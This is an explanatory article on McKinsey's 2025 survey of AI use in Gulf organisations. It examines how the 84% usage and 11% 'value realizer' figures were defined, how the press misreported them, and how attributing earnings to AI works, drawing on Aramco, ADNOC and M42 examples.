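# The survey finding that 84% of Gulf organisations use AI and 11% get measurable value from it

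## The survey behind the figures

In a 2025 survey of senior executives and board directors in the Gulf, 84% said that their organisations used artificial intelligence (AI). Only 11% reported that their organisations had adopted AI widely and that about 5% or more of their earnings came from it. The consultancy McKinsey & Company ran the survey in August and September 2025 with the GCC Board Directors Institute, which trains company directors. Alatovic, Isherwood and colleagues (2025) published the results that November in *The state of AI in GCC countries*. The Gulf here means the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC): Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

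The 84% and 11% figures date from late summer 2025, but the Arabian Post and Infomineo, a firm that sells data and AI services, both restated them in August 2026. Infomineo's *Fast on AI, Slow on Value* credits McKinsey's 2025 survey and lists the fieldwork months among its sources, but a reader who sees the figures second-hand can easily think they are new. McKinsey did publish a new AI survey on 25 August 2026, but it was the worldwide edition, and no newer Gulf edition has appeared as of early December 2026. Such figures can change within a year. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that the share of large organisations scaling AI agents rose from 27% to 40% between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the worldwide survey, though among smaller ones it stayed at 22%. (An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps of a task by itself.)

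Gulf governments and the companies close to them were then spending heavily on AI. G42, a technology group with links to the Abu Dhabi state, had launched Stargate UAE, a data-centre project, with a group of partners in May 2025. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN was building data centres with the chipmaker Nvidia and had announced a $5 billion investment with Amazon Web Services, and Qatar's government was investing in cloud capacity for AI. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it would bring its total investment in the Emirates to $15 billion by 2029. These investments concerned the supply of computing power, but there were also some prominent projects on the demand side. The oil company Saudi Aramco had built a generative AI model (one that produces text or other content) with 250 billion parameters to help analyse drilling plans and geological data, and Qatar had signed a five-year agreement with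 the American firm Scale AI to bring AI into government services. Such flagship projects are a poor guide to what banks, retailers and hospitals do. Alatovic and colleagues set out to learn whether ordinary demand was keeping pace with data-centre construction.

### Who ran the survey, and how

McKinsey sells advice on AI strategy and implementation, and the report presents the views of QuantumBlack, its AI arm. The closing recommendations (senior ownership of AI strategy, better technology foundations, a programme to change how staff work) resemble services that consultancies sell. McKinsey therefore has a commercial interest in finding a gap between AI use and value that advice might close. This doesn't imply that the survey answers are false, but the definition of "value" deserves scrutiny because McKinsey chose it.

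The GCC Board Directors Institute (GCC BDI) is a not-for-profit company with more than 4,500 members. McKinsey founded it in 2007 with Saudi Aramco, the chemicals company SABIC, the accounting and consulting firm PwC and four others, according to the institute's *Strategic partners and affiliates*. In its membership brochure, *Develop Your Networks* (2024), the institute calls itself completely independent but also says that representatives of its strategic partners, including McKinsey, sit on its Board of Governors. The institute's name on the survey is therefore weak evidence of outside scrutiny.

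In November 2025, the institute also released a separate survey on board effectiveness with the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles. According to the press release, carried in Mid-East.Info's *GCC boards advance on effectiveness, but fall short on AI readiness* (2025), 5% of 193 directors and executives reported a fully implemented plan for adopting AI. This figure is unrelated to the 5% of earnings in McKinsey's definition.

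For the McKinsey survey, 139 senior executives and board directors answered questions online. They came from all six countries and from five broad groups of sectors:

- industry, energy and infrastructure, which includes construction and real estate
- financial services
- consumer and professional services
- social, healthcare and education, which includes the public sector
- technology, media and telecommunications, which includes travel and logistics

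McKinsey also interviewed 14 senior executives about what helps or hinders adoption. The percentages come from the questionnaire, and most of the quoted remarks come from the interviews. Respondents reported on their own organisations, and Alatovic and colleagues warn that personal bias and different readings of the questions may have affected the answers.

Industry, energy and infrastructure supplied 32 of the organisations that reported using AI, more than any other group. Financial services and consumer and professional services supplied 22 each, and the remaining two groups 16 each. Without the total number of respondents in each sector, these counts do not show what share of each sector uses AI. Karan Soni, one of the McKinsey consultants who worked on the report, told the business newsletter EnterpriseAM that energy and infrastructure had many respondents in the sample, and that readers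 should not take this as a sign that the sector leads.

McKinsey had run similar Gulf surveys in 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 edition, *The state of AI in GCC countries*, it surveyed 119 executives and directors and held 21 interviews, and 62% of respondents reported AI use in at least one part of their organisation. The 2024 edition covered only generative AI, so some of its figures are not comparable. The rise in use from 62% to 84% therefore rests on two surveys, two years apart, each of fewer than 140 people.

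### From use to value

The survey counted an organisation as a user of AI if its respondent said that it regularly used AI in at least one business function. A business function is a broad kind of work, such as marketing and sales, human resources, manufacturing, or risk and legal affairs.

AI use was most common in service operations, such as customer care, and in marketing and sales. Alatovic and colleagues report the biggest rise in product and service development, from 13% in 2023 to 36% in 2025. But the 2023 figure is a share of all 119 respondents, while the 2025 figure is a share of the 110 whose organisations used AI. As a share of all 131 people who answered the 2025 question, the later figure is about 30%, so the rise is about 17 percentage points rather than the 23 in the report.

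A pilot is a limited first deployment that an organisation runs before deciding whether to extend it. In The National's *Most Gulf companies stuck in 'pilot purgatory' when using AI*, Soni used recruitment to explain how a pilot differs from wider use. A pilot is cheap and easy to start, but extending the same tool to the whole company is difficult because it means getting 20, 30 or 40 recruiters to use it effectively in their daily work. McKinsey counted an organisation as "scaling" when its respondent judged that AI use was growing across the organisation or was already fully in place.

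Earnings are an organisation's income minus its costs. A common measure is earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT). An organisation that attributes a share of its earnings to AI judges that it would not have made that part of its profit without AI. McKinsey calls an organisation a "value realizer" if it uses AI, is scaling or has scaled it, and attributes about 5% or more of its earnings to it.

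The three headline results work as successive filters, each letting through fewer organisations than the one before.

| Condition | Share of respondents | Answers behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI in at least one business function | 84% | 131 |
| Is scaling AI or has fully scaled it | 31% | 135 |
| Is a value realizer | 11% | not stated |

The largest drop, 53 percentage points, is between use and scale, compared with 20 between scale and value. Nearly three-quarters of the organisations that use AI without being value realizers had therefore not reached the stage at which McKinsey's earnings test could count in their favour, so the low figure for value partly reflects the low figure for scale.

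Dividing 31 by 84 suggests that about 37% of the organisations using AI were scaling it, and dividing 11 by 31 suggests that about 35% of those scaling it also passed the earnings test. The two steps therefore excluded similar shares of organisations, and roughly two in three of those scaling AI did not report a large enough effect on profit to qualify. These percentages are approximate because McKinsey left out people who skipped a question and, for the question on scale, those who answered that they did not know, so the denominators differ slightly between results. The second percentage also rests on few organisations, about 42 that were scaling AI and at most about 15 value realizers.

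McKinsey surveyed each organisation at a single point in time, and some may have begun to scale AI only weeks earlier. The 35% is therefore not a success rate, and the figures cannot show what share of today's pilots will eventually produce value.

Asked about AI maturity, 27% of respondents said that their organisations were experimenting, 27% that they were piloting and 15% that they were not using AI. Alatovic and colleagues add these three groups together when they write that more than two-thirds of organisations have not moved beyond pilots. Among organisations that use AI, the share is about 64%. Soni described organisations as being in "pilot purgatory", and The National put the phrase in its headline. The phrase fits at most the 27% that were piloting, and the survey does not show how long they had been doing so.

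Sixty percent of respondents said that their organisations used AI agents to some extent, but Alatovic and colleagues note that this covers everything from early exploration to full deployment. Most respondents (89%) planned to raise their AI budgets in the coming year.

### How "value realizer" became "measurable returns"

The definition of a value realizer has three parts and a threshold, so it is awkward to repeat in a headline. Some of the simplification began in the report itself. Just before giving the definition, Alatovic and colleagues describe many organisations as having little to show for their efforts, and they later cite the 11% again as evidence that few have extracted value from their investments. Neither statement follows from the test, because an organisation can fail it and still benefit from AI. A bank that had scaled AI and credited it with 3% of earnings would fail, and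 so would a retailer with large, carefully measured savings from AI in a single warehouse.

Press reports shortened the 11% finding from the start. On 13 November 2025 The National reported that only 11% of organisations were generating "measurable financial returns" from their investments, without mentioning the 5% threshold. EnterpriseAM wrote in its headline that only 11% "are seeing returns", but included the threshold in the article. The trade publication OGN News reported in *GCC AI adoption outpaces value creation despite infrastructure spending* that only 11% were generating "earnings from implementations".

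MENA TECH's *AI spending surges in the GCC* strayed furthest from the survey's wording, describing the 11% as the share of the region's businesses "generating profits from their AI investments". This implies that the other 89% made no profit from AI, which the three headline figures cannot support. McKinsey's test compares the gain from AI with the organisation's total earnings, not with the cost of the AI, so a large company's project can be very profitable and still fall below the 5% threshold.

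Consultancy-me.com's *McKinsey: GCC companies adopt AI at record rates* (December 2025) also miscopies two figures, giving the number of respondents as 39 instead of 139 and the 2023 rate of use as 64% instead of 62%.

By August 2026 the definition and the loose paraphrase were appearing together. Infomineo states the three conditions correctly, then says the organisations that met them reached "measurable outcomes". It adds that attributing earnings to AI requires a baseline, measured before the AI is introduced, and an agreed method of measuring. The survey required neither for an organisation to count as a value realizer, so an executive who had measured nothing could still put AI's share of earnings at 5%.

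## What it means to use AI and to scale it

McKinsey measured AI use with one question about the business functions in which respondents' organisations "regularly use AI", generative or not. Respondents could tick any of nine functions, name another, choose "not applicable" or state that their organisation had not adopted AI. Alatovic and colleagues counted an organisation as a user if the respondent ticked at least one function. Of the 131 people who answered, 110 did, which gives the 84%.

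The question set no minimum for staff, spending or time, and it did not define "regularly". Respondents might have had in mind a system that runs all day or a quarterly forecast.

A bank whose only AI is an old model that flags suspicious card payments counts as using AI, provided the model itself is AI, because the question covers AI that is not generative and the option for risk mentions fraud by name. The opening page of the previous year's questionnaire, GCC BDI and McKinsey's *State of AI in GCC* (2024), defines AI as a machine's ability to perform functions that people associate with human minds, such as understanding language. A model that learned from past frauds to recognise new ones fits this definition fairly well. Some banks may use a list of hand-written rules for the same job, and their respondents could answer either way. McKinsey seems to define AI broadly, since its 2023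 edition includes energy companies that control their processes with linear regression, a basic statistical technique, in a passage on companies already deploying AI.

A retailer counts as using AI if its marketing team pays for a chatbot and uses it regularly, even if nobody in the shops or warehouses uses AI. A ministry with AI in every department adds no more to the 84% than this retailer does. The list of functions suits companies better than ministries, which would have to put issuing permits or inspecting schools under service operations or "other".

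The question doesn't make clear whether an organisation counts as using AI if its staff use chatbots without approval. Such unapproved use may be common. In *AI at Work*, an employee survey by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), 87% of Gulf respondents reported using AI tools at work at least several times a week, and 63% said they would use them even without the company's authorisation. The second figure measures willingness rather than actual use, and some of those respondents may have all the permission they need. An executive who knows about unapproved use might tick a function, but one who doesn't know about it can't, so two firms whose staff use AI in the same way could be counted differently.

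### Where organisations use AI

The last column below puts the 2025 figures on the same footing as those for 2023, as shares of all respondents.

| Function | 2023, % of all 119 | 2025, % of 110 users | 2025, approximate % of all 131 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service operations | 29 | 45 | 38 |
| Marketing and sales | 34 | 45 | 38 |
| Product and service development (R&D in 2023) | 13 | 36 | 30 |
| Human resources | 14 | 34 | 28 |
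| Strategy and corporate finance | 13 | 27–28 | 23–24 |
| Software engineering and IT | no figure | 27–28 | 23–24 |
| Risk, legal and compliance | 15 | 22 | 18 |
| Supply chain and inventory | 21 | 20 | 17 |
| Manufacturing | 13 | 10 | 8 |

On this basis, AI use in marketing and sales rose by about 4 percentage points, not 11, while use in human resources doubled. Use in supply chain and manufacturing was slightly lower than in 2023, but the numbers are too small to establish a decline. In manufacturing, 11 organisations reported using AI in 2025, compared with about 15 in 2023.

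The table also suggests that organisations with AI used it in about 2.4 of the eight functions listed in both years, on average. That figure was the same in 2023 and 2025, although more organisations were using AI by 2025. It is a rough estimate, made by adding up the shares for those eight functions and dividing by the share of organisations using AI.

Only 11 organisations across all sectors reported using AI in manufacturing, so at least 21 of the 32 users in industry, energy and infrastructure used it for something else. However, an oil producer or a builder may not class its main work as manufacturing.

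Soni told The National that banks and retailers had led AI adoption in the Gulf and that manufacturers and others were now following. The 2023 survey supports only the claim about retailers. That year, 75% of retail respondents reported using AI, the highest share of any sector, while financial services lagged behind. Without sector totals for 2025, the survey can't show whether banks have since caught up.

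The 60% of respondents who reported using AI agents met a looser standard than the 84%, because early exploration counted. Alatovic and colleagues also describe agents broadly, as software that performs tasks on behalf of a user or another system. A company that had given three engineers a month to try one out could truthfully answer yes, and so could a company whose agents handled every customer complaint. The Gulf report does not separate the two, but McKinsey's worldwide survey, *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), does. In that survey, 62% of respondents were at least experimenting with agents, and only 23% were scaling one anywhere in the organisation.

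### The rise from 62% to 84%

The 2023 figure of 62% represents about 74 of 119 respondents, and the 2025 figure of 84% about 110 of 131. If both groups had been random samples and the true share had stayed the same, a gap of 22 percentage points would occur roughly once in 10,000 pairs of surveys. The 95% confidence interval for the rise (the range of true values compatible with the two results) runs from about 11 to 33 points.

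This calculation accounts only for chance variation in who was sampled, and neither group was a random sample. The two surveys also had different respondents, from a different mix of sectors. The five main sectors in the 2023 survey did not include government, healthcare or education, which together accounted for 16 of the AI users in 2025. That change alone cannot explain much of the rise, because leaving out respondents from those three sectors would lower the 2025 figure only from 84% to 82%, even if all of them used AI.

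Executives with something to report about AI may have been more willing to answer in 2025, and this is harder to rule out. For the worldwide survey, Tinkoff and colleagues checked their comparison of 2025 with 2026 against the 552 people who had answered in both years. McKinsey published no such check for the Gulf.

The wording may also have changed. Tinkoff and colleagues note that the worldwide survey counted organisations that had "adopted" AI in at least one function from 2020, and that the test became "regular use" in 2025. The 2023 Gulf edition describes AI as "being used" or "adopted" in at least one function, without the word "regularly", and does not print the question. Two of its chart captions read "more than one business function", apparently by mistake, since the text and chart headings contradict them.

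Such a change in wording could raise or lower the figure. "Regular use" is stricter in that it excludes a system that a company bought and then neglected, but looser in that it doesn't imply a decision by the organisation, as "adopted" does. An executive at a retail company in the Emirates told McKinsey in 2023 that it had run many pilots over a couple of years but had "never really adopted AI". Someone in that position might answer no to the older wording and yes to the newer one, even if nothing in the company had changed.

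In 2025, 58% of respondents said their organisations were piloting or scaling AI. If everyone in 2023 had taken "adopted" to mean at least a pilot, the fair comparison would be 62% in 2023 with 58% in 2025, and there would be no rise.

That assumption is extreme, and other evidence points to real growth. The worldwide figure rose from 55% in 2023 to 78% in 2024, before the wording changed. McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* (2025) attributes this growth largely to generative AI, which was still new to most companies when the 2023 Gulf survey took place. In McKinsey's *The state of gen AI in the Middle East's GCC countries* (2024), almost three-quarters of 140 respondents reported using generative AI in at least one function, more than the 62% that reported using AI of any kind in 2023.

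AI use in the Gulf very probably rose, but we can't tell from the two surveys by how much. Organisations that reported using AI in 2025 may also have put in less effort than those that reported it in 2023, since a team can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, whereas a fraud model takes months to build.

### Experimenting, piloting and scaling

A separate question asked respondents how they would characterise their organisation's use of AI. It had 135 usable answers.

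| Stage | What it meant | Share | Approximate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not using | No use of AI | 15% | 20 |
| Experimenting | Early testing of the technology | 27% | 36–37 |
| Piloting | Implementing a first use case | 27% | 36–37 |
| Scaling or fully scaled | Deployment growing across the organisation, or full deployment and integration | 31% | 42 |

Although 110 organisations reported using AI regularly, fewer than 80 were piloting or scaling it. Roughly 30 regular users must therefore have been only experimenting, apart from a few that may have skipped the question on stages. By their own account, more than a quarter of the organisations counted in the 84% had not begun to implement a first use case.

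The two answers are compatible. In the worldwide survey, McKinsey defined experimenting as "any use or early testing of AI", and a marketing team can use a chatbot every day in a company that has never run a formal pilot. Because the answers overlap, the 84% may include organisations that have not put AI into their operations.

These stages suit an organisation that starts with one application and gradually extends its use of AI, but other organisations are harder to place. Suppose a company gives every employee the same AI assistant and has no other AI. Its executives could fairly call it fully scaled because deployment has reached the whole organisation, but the assistant is also a first use case, which is how McKinsey defined a pilot. Now suppose another company has ten applications, all in its finance division. It is well past a first use case, but AI has not spread across the organisation.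 McKinsey set no number of applications, employees or departments that would settle either case.

ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, is an example of this difficulty. Waters reports in *ADNOC and SLB deploy AI platform across ADNOC rig fleet* that the company has deployed an AI-enabled operations centre across its fleet of more than 120 drilling rigs. This is about as complete as deployment can be for drilling, but it does not cover refining or fuel sales. An executive thinking only of this project could defend either "scaling" or "fully scaled", and a strict reader might accept neither.

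Alatovic and colleagues merged "scaling" with "fully scaled", so a company that began extending its first tool last month is counted with one that finished two years ago. Singla and colleagues separated the two answers in the worldwide survey and found that, among organisations using AI, 31% were scaling it and 7% had fully scaled it. If the 42 or so Gulf organisations in the merged group divided in the same proportion, about eight would have fully scaled AI. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because nothing published about the Gulf survey shows the actual split.

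Press accounts have made the merged group sound more advanced than it is. In *From AI pilots to production in the GCC*, an opinion piece for Arab News, Thomas (2026) writes that 31% of organisations "have scaled or fully deployed" AI, but the survey answer also covered organisations whose deployment was growing.

### From a pilot to wide use

A pilot and a wide deployment may use the same model and differ mostly in what surrounds it, as a healthcare project in Abu Dhabi illustrates. The company M42 runs the Capital Health Screening Centre, where visa applicants have chest X-rays to check for tuberculosis. Radiologists traditionally read every image. M42 developed a model called AIRIS-TB to take over the reports on X-rays that show nothing wrong, and tested it at the centre on more than a million scans over two years.

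When an organisation scales a pilot, the data change first. A pilot team can choose a clean set of past cases, but a tool in daily use has to handle whatever arrives, including blurred images and incomplete records. M42's test was unusually large, which makes it more informative than most pilots about ordinary conditions. *Population-scale cross-sectional observational study for AI-powered TB screening on one million CXRs* (Munjal, Al Mahrooqi and colleagues, 2025) presents the results. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI algorithm validated for tuberculosis screening*, the model missed 1.57% of abnormal X-rays, compared with 1.85% for radiologists, and missed no cases of tuberculosis. The centre's medical director co-authored the study, so this was not an outside evaluation.

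Other organisations may have to repair their data before they can attempt anything similar. The chief technology officer of a large education organisation told McKinsey in 2024 that its 20 to 25 applications kept data in so many separate stores that staff could hardly draw useful conclusions from it. The organisation decided to build a central platform, but first had to find out what data it held.

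The tool must then become part of radiologists' routine work. During a trial, they can keep reading every scan while the model runs alongside them, which is safe but saves no time. M42 says the model could cut their workload by up to 80%, but most of that saving depends on radiologists no longer reading the images it clears. M42 describes a system in which the model immediately flags abnormal X-rays for a radiologist to review. The software therefore has to receive each image, return a result and send flagged images to the right person without delaying the queue. M42 says the centre can process 2,000 AI-assisted X-rays a day, so even a brief failure would affect many people.

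Once a radiologist no longer reads every image, someone has to answer for the reports that no doctor has checked. The project team can do that during a trial, but in routine use the people who run the service have to. The chief AI officer of a luxury goods company described such a handover to McKinsey in 2025. Each project there starts with a definition of success, and the business team takes ownership of the projects that meet it. The company stops the others.

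A deployed model also needs continuing support. Staff have to notice when its error rate rises, for instance because the centre has bought new X-ray machines, and test each new version before it goes into service. McKinsey gives the example of a customer-service chatbot, which will keep meeting users' needs only if the company regularly updates its training data. New uses add to the work. The screening centre's medical director has suggested that the model could learn to detect lung cancer, pneumonia and emphysema, but success with tuberculosis would not show that it was reliable for any of these.

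Finally, scaling AI turns small, temporary costs into large, continuous ones. Each extra user or image adds computing costs, and the organisation must also pay for maintenance, training and human review. About one in five respondents to McKinsey's 2026 worldwide survey said operating costs had led their organisations to limit their use of AI.

ADNOC's spending gives some idea of the scale. Its supplier AIQ tested ENERGYai, a system of AI agents for finding and producing oil and gas, in a 90-day trial, according to Finance Middle East's *ADNOC awards AIQ $340 million contract to deploy AI across upstream operations*. The contract that followed is worth $340 million over three years, or about $113 million a year. JPT's *AIQ Announces $340 Million Contract From ADNOC for Deployment of Agentic AI* adds that it includes related AI products as well as ENERGYai, so the sum covers more than the running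 cost of one tool, and part of it presumably pays for development.

Although ADNOC had committed the money, JPT reported that the company would test the first operational version, which would have five agents, at several production sites before extending it. An ADNOC executive answering McKinsey's question at that point could have called ENERGYai a pilot because of the tests, or said it was scaling because of the contract.

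## What counts as measurable value

Alatovic and colleagues define a value realizer by three conditions, which concern use, scale and a 5% share of earnings. An organisation can hardly scale AI without using it, so in practice the 11% depends on scale and earnings.

The report's earnings threshold is "at least" 5% in the main text but "more than" 5% in a note under one of the charts. OGN News repeated the first version and Infomineo the second. The difference affects only organisations at exactly 5%, but an executive who is estimating will probably give a round number such as 5%. The survey has at most about 15 value realizers, so two answers of exactly 5% would move the headline figure by more than a percentage point.

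McKinsey published its questions on use, maturity, capabilities and risks, but not the one on earnings. We therefore can't tell whether respondents gave a number or chose a range, which year they meant, or whether they deducted the cost of the AI. "Earnings" could mean profit before or after tax. The definition also doesn't distinguish between profit from using AI and profit from selling it. A company that rents out computing power for AI could attribute most of its earnings to AI even if AI hadn't improved any of its own work.

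### Gains that the 11% leaves out

The earnings condition excludes organisations whose measured gain is too small, such as the bank at 3% in the earlier example. A currency dealer that makes 8% of its earnings with a single AI pricing tool still doesn't meet the scale condition if its respondent calls the tool a pilot, because the company isn't yet scaling AI.

The share of organisations with some measurable gain could therefore be much higher than 11%. In McKinsey's 2026 worldwide survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some effect on EBIT, but only 6% met a similar 5% test.

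McKinsey has also used other thresholds. In the 2023 Gulf edition, Alatovic and colleagues described high-performing companies as those that derive 20% or more of their earnings from AI. If McKinsey had applied a 20% threshold to the 2025 answers, the share of organisations counted as getting measurable value would have been 11% or lower, while a 1% threshold would have made it 11% or higher.

### A worked example

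The firms in this table are invented. Assume that both are scaling AI, so that only the earnings condition matters.

| Firm | Earnings | Contribution from AI | AI's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm | $100 million | $4 million | 4% | Fails |
| Small firm | $10 million | $0.6 million | 6% | Passes |
| Large firm after a bad year | $60 million | $4 million | 6.7% | Passes |

The large firm's AI is worth nearly seven times as much as the small firm's, yet only the small firm counts as a value realizer. Then the large firm loses a major customer for reasons unrelated to AI, and its earnings fall to $60 million. It now counts as a value realizer with the same AI, because a contribution of $4 million is enough whenever earnings are $80 million or less.

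Growth has the opposite effect. If the small firm's earnings rise above $12 million while AI still contributes $0.6 million, the firm no longer counts as a value realizer. At exactly $12 million, it qualifies under the definition in the report's text but not the one in the chart note.

A company's profit margin also affects whether it passes. Suppose two companies each have sales of $1 billion, and AI saves each of them $10 million a year. A manufacturer that keeps 25% of its sales as profit earns $250 million, so AI accounts for 4% of its profit and it fails. A supermarket chain that keeps 5% earns $50 million, so AI accounts for 20% and it passes easily.

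### Oil producers, ministries and start-ups

Gulf oil producers can find the threshold hard to reach because even a very successful cost-cutting project is small next to their earnings. Aramco spent an average of $3.51 to extract each barrel of oil or its equivalent in gas and sold its crude for an average of $69.20 a barrel, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

Whether a respondent reports measurable value can depend heavily on which part of the company they have in mind. In refining, for example, an industry expert told McKinsey in 2023 that a few Gulf refineries were using machine learning to optimise their whole process and saving up to $1 a barrel. Aramco, with a net refining capacity of 4.2 million barrels a day, would gain about $1.5 billion a year if it ran at full capacity and saved $1 on every barrel. This is a hypothetical figure, not one that Aramco has reported.

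It would equal 0.8% of the company's EBIT in 2025, which was $186.8 billion. But Aramco's downstream segment, which covers refining, chemicals and fuel sales, had an adjusted EBIT of only $10 billion, and the same saving would equal 15% of that. An executive answering for the downstream business could therefore pass, while a colleague answering for the whole company failed. (Adjusted EBIT leaves out unusual items such as write-downs. Without the adjustment, the segment made a loss of $2.5 billion and had no earnings to attribute.)

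The share of an oil company's EBIT that comes from AI also depends on oil prices. Aramco's average price for crude fell from $80.20 a barrel in 2024 to $69.20 in 2025, and its EBIT fell by 9%. If AI had contributed the same amount in both years, that share would have risen by about a tenth.

A ministry might use AI to save thousands of hours of work on permits, but it has no earnings to compare the saving with. Its respondent could enter zero, skip the question or think of the budget instead, and McKinsey doesn't explain how it treated such answers. The effect on the headline figure is probably modest. Only 16 of the organisations using AI came from the group that includes the public sector, along with education and pharmaceuticals. If none of the 16 was a value realizer, leaving them all out would raise the 11% to about 12.5%.

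The arithmetic can give strange results for start-ups. If a start-up lost $5 million last year and would have lost $7 million without AI, then AI was worth $2 million to it, but it can't attribute 5% of its earnings to AI because it made a loss. If it makes a profit of $1 million this year and AI is still worth $2 million, the share of earnings attributed to AI is 200%.

### What Aramco and ADNOC report

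Aramco publishes an estimate of the value of its technology, called Technology Realized Value. The estimate covers avoided capital spending and operating costs, plus extra revenue, measured against a business baseline. It counts only technologies that Aramco owns and has deployed in its operations, and Aramco says a third party verifies the metric. For 2025 the total was $5.3 billion, of which $2.6 billion came from AI.

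| Aramco's earnings in 2025 | Amount | AI's $2.6 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| EBIT | $186.8 billion | 1.4% |
| Adjusted EBIT | $198.6 billion | 1.3% |
| Net income (after tax) | $93.4 billion | 2.8% |

Aramco falls short of the 5% threshold on all three measures. To reach it on EBIT, the company would have needed about $9.3 billion from AI, more than three and a half times what it reported. McKinsey did not name the organisations in its survey, so Aramco may not have taken part. But if it had, and had answered in line with its own accounts, it would have been among the 89%, even though it puts its gain from AI at $2.6 billion a year. Being in that group therefore does not mean that an organisation gets no measurable value from AI.

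The 1.4% is probably too high as a share of earnings, because Aramco's metric includes avoided capital spending. A company that cancels a $1 billion plant saves $1 billion in cash, but accountants would have spread its cost over the plant's working life. If that was 20 years, the cancellation would raise earnings by about $50 million a year. Aramco's definition also doesn't mention deducting the cost of the AI, and the company increased its computing capacity for AI tenfold in 2025. On the other hand, the metric leaves out any gain from AI that Aramco bought from others.

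The value a company reports from AI also depends on what it calls AI. Aramco's list of "impactful AI solutions" includes a linear programming model that helps it plan production across its Saudi refineries and other downstream plants. Linear programming is a mathematical method for finding the best plan within a set of limits, and refiners were using it decades before the current wave of AI. If the $2.6 billion includes this model's savings, a stricter definition of AI would give a lower figure.

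Some press coverage has not distinguished AI from technology in general. According to the headline of Asharq Al-Awsat's *Nasser from Davos* (2026), AI generated $6 billion for Aramco. In the article, the company's chief executive, Amin Nasser, says that all its technology was worth $6 billion in 2023 and 2024, and attributes half of that to AI. Even if all $3 billion had come in 2024, it would have been only 1.5% of Aramco's EBIT that year.

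The same confusion could change a survey answer. Someone who counted all $5.3 billion of Aramco's 2025 technology value as AI value, and divided it by net income instead of EBIT, would get 5.7% and report that the company met the survey's threshold.

Abu Dhabi's state oil company announced that it generated $500 million in value in 2023 from more than 30 AI tools (ADNOC, 2024). That amount's share of the group's earnings is unknown without a matching profit figure for the whole group, but it would reach 5% only if the group earned $10 billion or less that year.

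### How to attribute earnings to AI

A careful comparison can closely estimate what a company would have earned without AI, although no one can observe this directly. For example, a hypothetical insurer might give its claims handlers an AI assistant.

Before introducing the assistant, the insurer records a baseline average of $50 in staff pay per claim. A year later, the offices with the assistant spend $42. The insurer also simplified its claim forms that year, so it uses the offices that don't yet have the assistant as a comparison group. Their cost fell by $3, to $47, without AI, so the assistant accounts for about $5 of the $8 saved per claim.

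This reasoning assumes that both groups of offices would have changed in the same way without AI. If the most enthusiastic managers got the assistant first, their offices might have improved faster anyway. The insurer can reduce this problem by introducing the assistant in stages and choosing the order at random. Every office eventually gets it, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. If staff in the waiting offices are already using unapproved chatbots, the comparison will understate what AI can do.

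The offices with the assistant handle 200,000 claims a year, so at $5 a claim the gain is $1 million. The insurer pays $250,000 for licences and computing, and $350,000 for people to train the handlers and check the assistant's work, which leaves $400,000. If the insurer earns $20 million a year, AI accounts for 2% of its earnings, and the insurer fails the test. An executive who credited AI with the full $8 a claim and ignored the costs would calculate a gain of $1.6 million, or 8% of earnings, and the insurer would pass comfortably.

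Staff costs can be larger than this. According to The National, McKinsey estimates that each $1 spent on technology requires $4 to $5 of change management, which means helping staff adopt the tool and change how they work. On that estimate, the insurer would need to spend at least $1 million on top of the $250,000, and the assistant would lose money in its first year. Some of this spending would be one-off. McKinsey also sells change management, so it has an interest in a high figure.

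Many organisations may not know their costs well enough to do this calculation. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,145 business leaders in 20 countries and territories. Among organisations with full visibility of their AI running costs, 15% reported an established return on investment, compared with 3% of those without full visibility. This doesn't show that tracking costs makes AI more profitable, because an organisation has to know its costs before it can establish a return, and those that track them may also be better run.

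Time savings can be a real benefit without raising profit. If the assistant saves each claims handler an hour a day, the insurer's profit rises only when it spends less on pay or uses the hour for work that brings in money.

Large companies also have to avoid counting the same gain twice. A retailer might introduce an AI sales forecast and an AI system for ordering stock in the same year, and see the cost of unsold goods fall by $2 million. If both project teams claim the whole saving, their reports will add up to $4 million. The finance department can catch this by checking the claims against the accounts. One executive told Alatovic and colleagues that every AI project in the organisation needed a committee's approval, and that its expected financial benefits had to be included in the profit-and-loss forecasts. Exaggerated claims would then show up as a shortfall against the forecast.

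An executive at a utility in the Emirates told McKinsey in 2024 that the business had carried out hundreds of generative AI projects, "claiming gazillions in impact. But I still can't see that on my P&L". The same savings may have been counted in more than one project, the projects' costs may have cancelled out the gains, or the gains may never have existed.

Respondents to the Gulf survey could guess AI's share of earnings without checking it. An executive who has championed AI has a reason to guess high. Another may guess low after forgetting about a fraud model that has been running for ten years. Board directors also took part, and they may find the question harder because they are usually further from daily operations.

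The 2024 survey suggests that some respondents claim large gains without much measurement. Ten respondents reported that their organisations earned more than 5% of their profit from generative AI and met McKinsey's other conditions that year for being value realizers. Only seven of the ten said that their organisations had a system for tracking key performance indicators. Among the other respondents, 39%, or about 50 people, said the same. Most of the organisations that tracked results in this way were therefore not value realizers.

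The ten were concentrated in energy and materials, financial services and advanced manufacturing. Aramco attributed 1.4% of its 2025 EBIT to AI of all kinds, so it's surprising that energy companies claimed more than 5% from generative AI alone a year earlier. They may have been much smaller, with lower earnings, but their estimates may also have been generous.

### Benefits outside earnings

Even a perfect measure of earnings would miss some of AI's benefits. If M42's screening model helps doctors find a case of tuberculosis sooner, the patient and those around them benefit most, and little of this appears in the company's profit. ADNOC credits its AI tools with avoiding up to a million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2022 and 2023, but avoiding emissions would raise its earnings only if it also saved fuel or other costs.

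Better service may not reach the accounts either. In the 2023 edition, Alatovic and colleagues mention that the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority's virtual assistant had answered about 6.8 million queries since 2017. If customers got their answers faster, they saved time, but the utility would not necessarily have earned more. (The number of queries doesn't show whether the answers were any good, so this isn't a measure of value as it stands.)

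Employees can benefit from AI without any visible effect on profit. In the 2026 worldwide survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 80% of respondents who used AI in their jobs said it had made them more productive, and about half said it helped them make better decisions. Respondents also reported improvements in innovation and in customer and employee satisfaction. Some who saw no effect on their organisation's EBIT still reported financial gains in particular business functions. Such gains may be too small to show in the organisation's total profit, or higher costs elsewhere may offset them.

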